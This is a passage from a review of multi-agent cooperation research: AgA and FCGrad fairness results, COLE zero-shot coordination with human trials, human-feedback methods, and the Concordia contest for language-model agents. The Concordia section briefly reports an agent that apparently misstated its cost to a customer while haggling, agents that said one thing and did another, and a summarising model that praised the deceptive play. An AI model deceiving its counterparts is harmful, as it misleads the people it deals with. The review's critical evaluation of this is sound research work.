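Li and Zhang also built a harder test, Selfish-MMM2, from a StarCraft II battle in which ten units of three kinds face a larger army. Each unit earns reward only for the damage it does and loses reward if it dies, so a healing aircraft that can't attack earns nothing for healing. Agents trained with AgA won 92.64% of their battles, almost 24 percentage points more than the next best method. This is good evidence that AgA can get agents to work as a team despite selfish rewards, but the win rate doesn't measure how well the team's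 play served each unit's own interests.

### Is it fairer?

Li and Zhang present AgA as balancing the interests of all team members, and cite an equality score that is 1 when all agents get the same reward. In Cleanup, AgA scored 0.959, compared with 0.841 for selfish agents. But in Cleanup and Harvest, the collective loss combines the sum of rewards with a term that compares each agent's reward with the others' and is meant to spread rewards more evenly. AgA was therefore trained directly for equality, so the score doesn't show that adjusting the gradient makes rewards more equal.

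The Harvest result is even weaker evidence, because selfish agents already scored 0.973 for equality there and AgA scored 0.982 with the same setting of λ. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports high equality in Harvest for every method tested and suggests that equality may be easy to achieve in that game. In the public goods game, the two players' rewards automatically become equal as both approach full contribution.

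Kim and Sycara (2025) argue in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* that AgA guarantees neither fairness nor steady improvement and needs extra computation. Their alternative, FCGrad, checks whether an agent's own gradient and the collective gradient point in conflicting directions. If they do, it follows the gradient of whichever objective is doing worse, after removing the part that would harm the other objective. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of the two gradients.

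They changed three SocialJax games to make fairness difficult. In Coins, 15 out of 16 coins belonged to one of the two agents. In Cleanup and Harvest, which had four agents, some always started close to the apples and others further away. The collective objective was the average reward, with no equality term. The table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same.

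| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

AgA was less fair than FCGrad in all three games but fairer than optimising the collective reward alone, so including the agents' own gradients seems to help. Its rewards were a bigger problem than its fairness, as Kim and Sycara report that it struggled to learn at all in Cleanup. In Harvest, it did better than methods based mainly on individual rewards but worse than FCGrad.

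These results come from Kim and Sycara, who designed the rival method FCGrad, trained agents four times with each method and tuned FCGrad's weighting for each game. Their proof that rewards become equal assumes that conflicts between the gradients keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen in practice. Their proof of steady improvement considers one agent's update at a time, but in training all the agents change at once. Still, AgA's large lead in Cleanup did not hold when the starting positions and implementation changed, and the three runs in the original tests were too few to rule that out.

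### Who could use each method

Reward transfer suits agents with different owners. Each owner can still build an agent that maximises the reward it receives, and under the right contract that agent will cooperate. This requires the owners to sign the contract and someone to be able to enforce it. For example, two delivery companies might share revenue so that their robots stop blocking each other, without either company seeing how the other's robots work.

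AgA requires no contract, but someone must be able to see every agent's rewards during training and adjust every agent's policy. A company could realistically do this for its own fleet. If its robots competed with another company's, it would have little reason to accept an adjustment that sometimes works against them, and it could retrain them on their own rewards afterwards. AgA also doesn't protect agents from outsiders, since agents that have learned to clean the river for one another may keep cleaning it for a newcomer that only picks apples.

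## Unfamiliar partners and human values: people, feedback and the Concordia contest

A newcomer can disrupt a team even if they share the same goal. Suppose two cooks can make either onion soup or tomato soup, and each recipe needs three of one ingredient. Two agents that always train together may settle on onions and score well, because each can rely on the other to fetch onions. If a person replaces one of them and starts a tomato soup, the remaining agent may add an onion and ruin it. To avoid this, the agent would need to cooperate with a partner it never met in training, without further learning, which researchers call zero-shot coordination.

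The failure comes from self-play, in which an agent practises with itself and picks up conventions that work only with partners who share them. The usual remedy is to train with a varied population of partners and maximise the average reward. But the average can rise even when the agent does far worse with one partner. For example, if an agent's scores with three partners change from 60, 60 and 60 to 100, 100 and 10, its average rises from 60 to 70.

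Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), including Du, call this problem cooperative incompatibility in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*. The team came from the University of Manchester, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and King's. They found the problem in MEP, a leading method that trains agents with a deliberately varied population. MEP's average reward kept rising, but after a while many policies in its population scored higher with older partners than with the newest ones.

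### Finding and repairing poor pairings

Their method, COLE, adds one policy to the population at a time. In each round, the algorithm records how well every pair of policies scores together. It then draws an arrow from each policy to the partner with which it scores highest, not counting itself. If the population has n policies and Iᵢ arrows point to policy i, then the preference centrality of i is

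η(i) = 1 − Iᵢ/(n − 1)

This is 0 if every other policy does best with i, and 1 if none does. Each new policy should come as close to 0 as possible.

The algorithm then chooses practice partners for the new policy. The main version of COLE does this using the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings among its members. If members join one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the group's value, averaged over every possible order of joining. COLE calculates a group's value from the scores of its pairs, giving more weight to policies that are unpopular as partners. It then inverts the results, so that policies with low Shapley values become the most likely practice partners. With up to 50 policies, there are too many orders to check, so the algorithm estimates the values from a random sample.

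Write φ for the resulting probabilities and w(s, p) for the average score of policies s and p together. Training adjusts the new policy s to maximise

J(s) = E[w(s, p)] + α w(s, s)

where E is the average over partners p drawn from φ, and α sets the importance of self-play. Li and colleagues settled on one part self-play to three parts practice with difficult partners. Without any self-play, their agent did worse with some skilled partners. In one recorded game, it blocked a partner that was trying to serve a dish, and the two stood in each other's way for about 11 seconds.

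They also prove that COLE converges to a policy that all the others prefer, at least locally. However, the proof assumes that every round of training produces one of the most preferred policies so far, and producing such a policy is the hard part. A preferred partner can also be a poor one, because an η of 0 means only that the others do better with this policy than with any other policy in the population. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will work well with people outside that population.

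### Tests with programs and with people

The tests used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. In the Cramped Room kitchen, they can score well with little coordination. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and plates while the other has the pots and the serving area, so neither can finish a soup alone.

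Li and colleagues first paired COLE with a program trained to imitate recorded human play, and COLE beat its rivals in all five kitchens. The researchers then paired each method's agent with the other methods' agents. The rivals included PBT, which trains a population together without deliberately keeping it varied. The table shows COLE's average score and the best rival's.

| Kitchen | COLE | Best rival |
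| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 212.8 | 209.8 (PBT) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 178.8 | 179.8 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | 166.3 | 158.8 (PBT) |
| Forced Coordination | 86.4 | 70.3 (PBT) |
| Counter Circuit | 105.8 | 76.7 (MEP) |

Li and colleagues describe COLE's lead as significant in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages. But they treat a four-point difference between two versions of COLE as within the margin of error, and by that standard so is its three-point lead in Cramped Room. COLE leads clearly in Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other, and in Counter Circuit, where they easily block each other in narrow aisles.

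Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recruited 148 people from Shanghai Jiao Tong University for the human trial in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They excluded 18 for problems such as incomplete answers or zeros for everything. Of the 130 who remained, 70 had never played Overcooked. Each person played ten one-minute games, one with COLE and one with a randomly assigned rival agent in each kitchen. The two agents looked the same except for the colour of their chef's hats.

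Afterwards, the participants compared their two partners on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues converted the answers to a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE.

| Question | Self-play | PBT | FCP | MEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which cooperated more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which did you prefer? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Which did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

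FCP trains an agent with saved versions of self-play agents from different stages of their training. COLE scored higher in every comparison, but the scores measure how strongly people preferred one agent, not the share of people who preferred COLE. The score of 0.68 against MEP corresponds to about 5 on the original scale, which the questionnaire described as a weak preference. With four other methods in the study, only about 32 people compared COLE with any one of them.

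MEP scored slightly higher than COLE in the Coordination Ring, and people also rated it slightly higher. It always walked counterclockwise, so people soon learned to keep out of its way, whereas COLE varied its route and got into more conflicts. Predictability is an advantage in a partner, and MEP's higher score suggests that people were right to value it, though Li and colleagues think it gave them a mistaken impression of how much MEP contributed. COLE's training rewards an agent for working well with many partners but doesn't reward it for being predictable.

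COLE handles only two players, and each kitchen needs its own training run of one to two days. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the tasks instead of the partners. They trained agents with a single partner across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens and other coordination problems, and these agents outperformed competitive baselines when working with people. A varied population of partners may therefore be unnecessary if the tasks vary enough.

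### Learning from people's judgements

In Overcooked, the designers have already set the goal of serving soup. Value alignment also requires finding out what people want or think is right, and Du has co-written several papers that use such judgements in training.

Two of them use text adventures, in which an agent reads a description of its surroundings and responds with a command. An agent that learns only from points may learn to steal if stealing is the quickest way to score. The Jiminy Cricket benchmark attaches moral labels to events in these games, so researchers can measure immoral behaviour as well as points. In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) had already reduced immoral behaviour while improving performance in various games.

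The next step was to adapt agents' moral behaviour to individual people's values. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) note that language models have some moral awareness, but that human morality is complex and often implicit. Their method, HuMAL, learns a person's values from a small amount of feedback and uses them to guide the agent. With both simulated and real feedback, HuMAL improved performance and reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games, and it could adapt to different people's values.

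HuMAL takes its values from whoever gives the feedback. This suits a personal assistant but offers little protection if that person has few scruples. The benchmark's moral labels reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them, so a fall in behaviour labelled immoral is evidence of alignment with the user only where the user and the labellers agree.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, use human feedback to train a team. Du wrote the paper with Ziyan Wang at King's and two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Training pauses at most five times so that people, who may or may not be experts, can watch recordings of the agents and comment in ordinary language. A language model works out which agent each comment concerns and turns it into an extra reward by filling in a template. For example, someone might suggest that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion.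 The red chef then receives the additional reward

−‖position of the red chef − position of the onion‖

which rises as the chef gets closer to the onion. On its own, this would teach the chef to stand by the onion forever, the usual danger of hand-written bonuses. M3HF therefore keeps the original team reward and adds the new one to it. The weight of each comment's reward fades over time, and the algorithm also adjusts it according to how well the agents perform. This is a cruder version of the check that LIIR's outer step provides, and it limits the damage from bad advice.

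In a version of Overcooked where agents chop vegetables and serve salads, M3HF consistently outperformed strong baselines. Wang and colleagues also prove that averaging over enough recordings gives an accurate estimate of the agents' performance. The proof doesn't address the method's other assumption, that the person starts out knowing better than the agents how to do the task.

M3HF captures people's know-how more than their values, because the designer's original reward still defines success. Suppose someone asks the chefs to slow down so that they stop bumping into each other. If slowing down lowers the team's score, the algorithm will tend to give the comment less weight, even if the person made it for safety rather than to raise the score.

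HuMAL learns personal values, and M3HF combines several people's advice on a goal that someone has already set. Neither is designed to settle a disagreement about what the goal should be.

### Language models as the agents

In M3HF, a language model only interprets comments, but Du has also studied language models that make the decisions themselves. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) examines the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models wrote complete strategies for the game that were meant to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which language model had written them, so a company's choice of model could affect how a system of agents behaves.

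The AI Security Institute project that Du leads, announced in May 2025, examines the same question in models already on the market. King's College London says its total funding from the institute is up to £400,000. This is twice the maximum for a single grant, so it must cover at least one other project.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners whose interests differed from their own. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The paper lists Du, who did not organise the contest, among the participants with notable contributions, along with Shuqing Shi and Ziyan Wang of King's.

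Concordia is a simulated world made of text. Agents describe what they try to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The contest had five settings:

- In Pub Coordination, friends try to meet at the same pub although they prefer different ones, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and need support from influential villagers.
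- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but each can earn money by working while the others strike.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

Each agent was tested in both roles that Du and Leibo distinguished in their 2023 review. In resident tests, copies of the agent formed the majority and met a few outsiders, who might try to exploit them. In visitor tests, the agent was in the minority.

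All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants supplied only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or break a decision into several questions. This stopped richer teams from winning with a more powerful model.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible in a scenario) to 1 (the best possible). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent, and most of the others did about as well or worse.

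Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The top agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a form of norm enforcement. But the labels overlap. Every setting except Haggling is labelled for persuasion, so the agents' apparent difficulty with persuasion may partly come from something else those four settings share.

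The paper's appendix doesn't match entries to their authors, but an agent called "shuqing_bossy" was probably the King's entry, given Shuqing Shi's name. In the main ranking of 26 agents, it came 13th and the baseline came 16th. Under four other ranking methods, it was ahead of the baseline once, tied twice and very slightly behind once, so the two were roughly level.

One of its games shows why cooperation is hard to score. Playing a fruit seller with bruised apples, the agent told a customer that it had paid two coins for each apple, then offered them at one and a half and later at one and a quarter. Both offers were below cost if the seller was telling the truth about what it had paid, but a language model that summarised the game praised its flexibility and cooperative intent.

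An agent's results also depended heavily on its partners. In the final round, the top five agents and the baseline played one another, and the agent that had led the main ranking came last, below the baseline. The winner looked for common ground between the other players while tracking its own expected profit.

Smith and colleagues warn that several participants' agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. The teams may have tuned these agents too closely to the practice scenarios, which would make the low scores weaker evidence of the limits of language models. The final evaluation had only 14 new scenarios, all in text. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant output, and contestants found that their agents would say one thing and then do another.

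Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the 0.426 is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Stronger models should lose track of their goals less often and argue more persuasively. But an agent can use persuasion to exploit its partners as well as cooperate with them, so higher scores on these skills wouldn't be enough to show an agent is safe to deploy among strangers.
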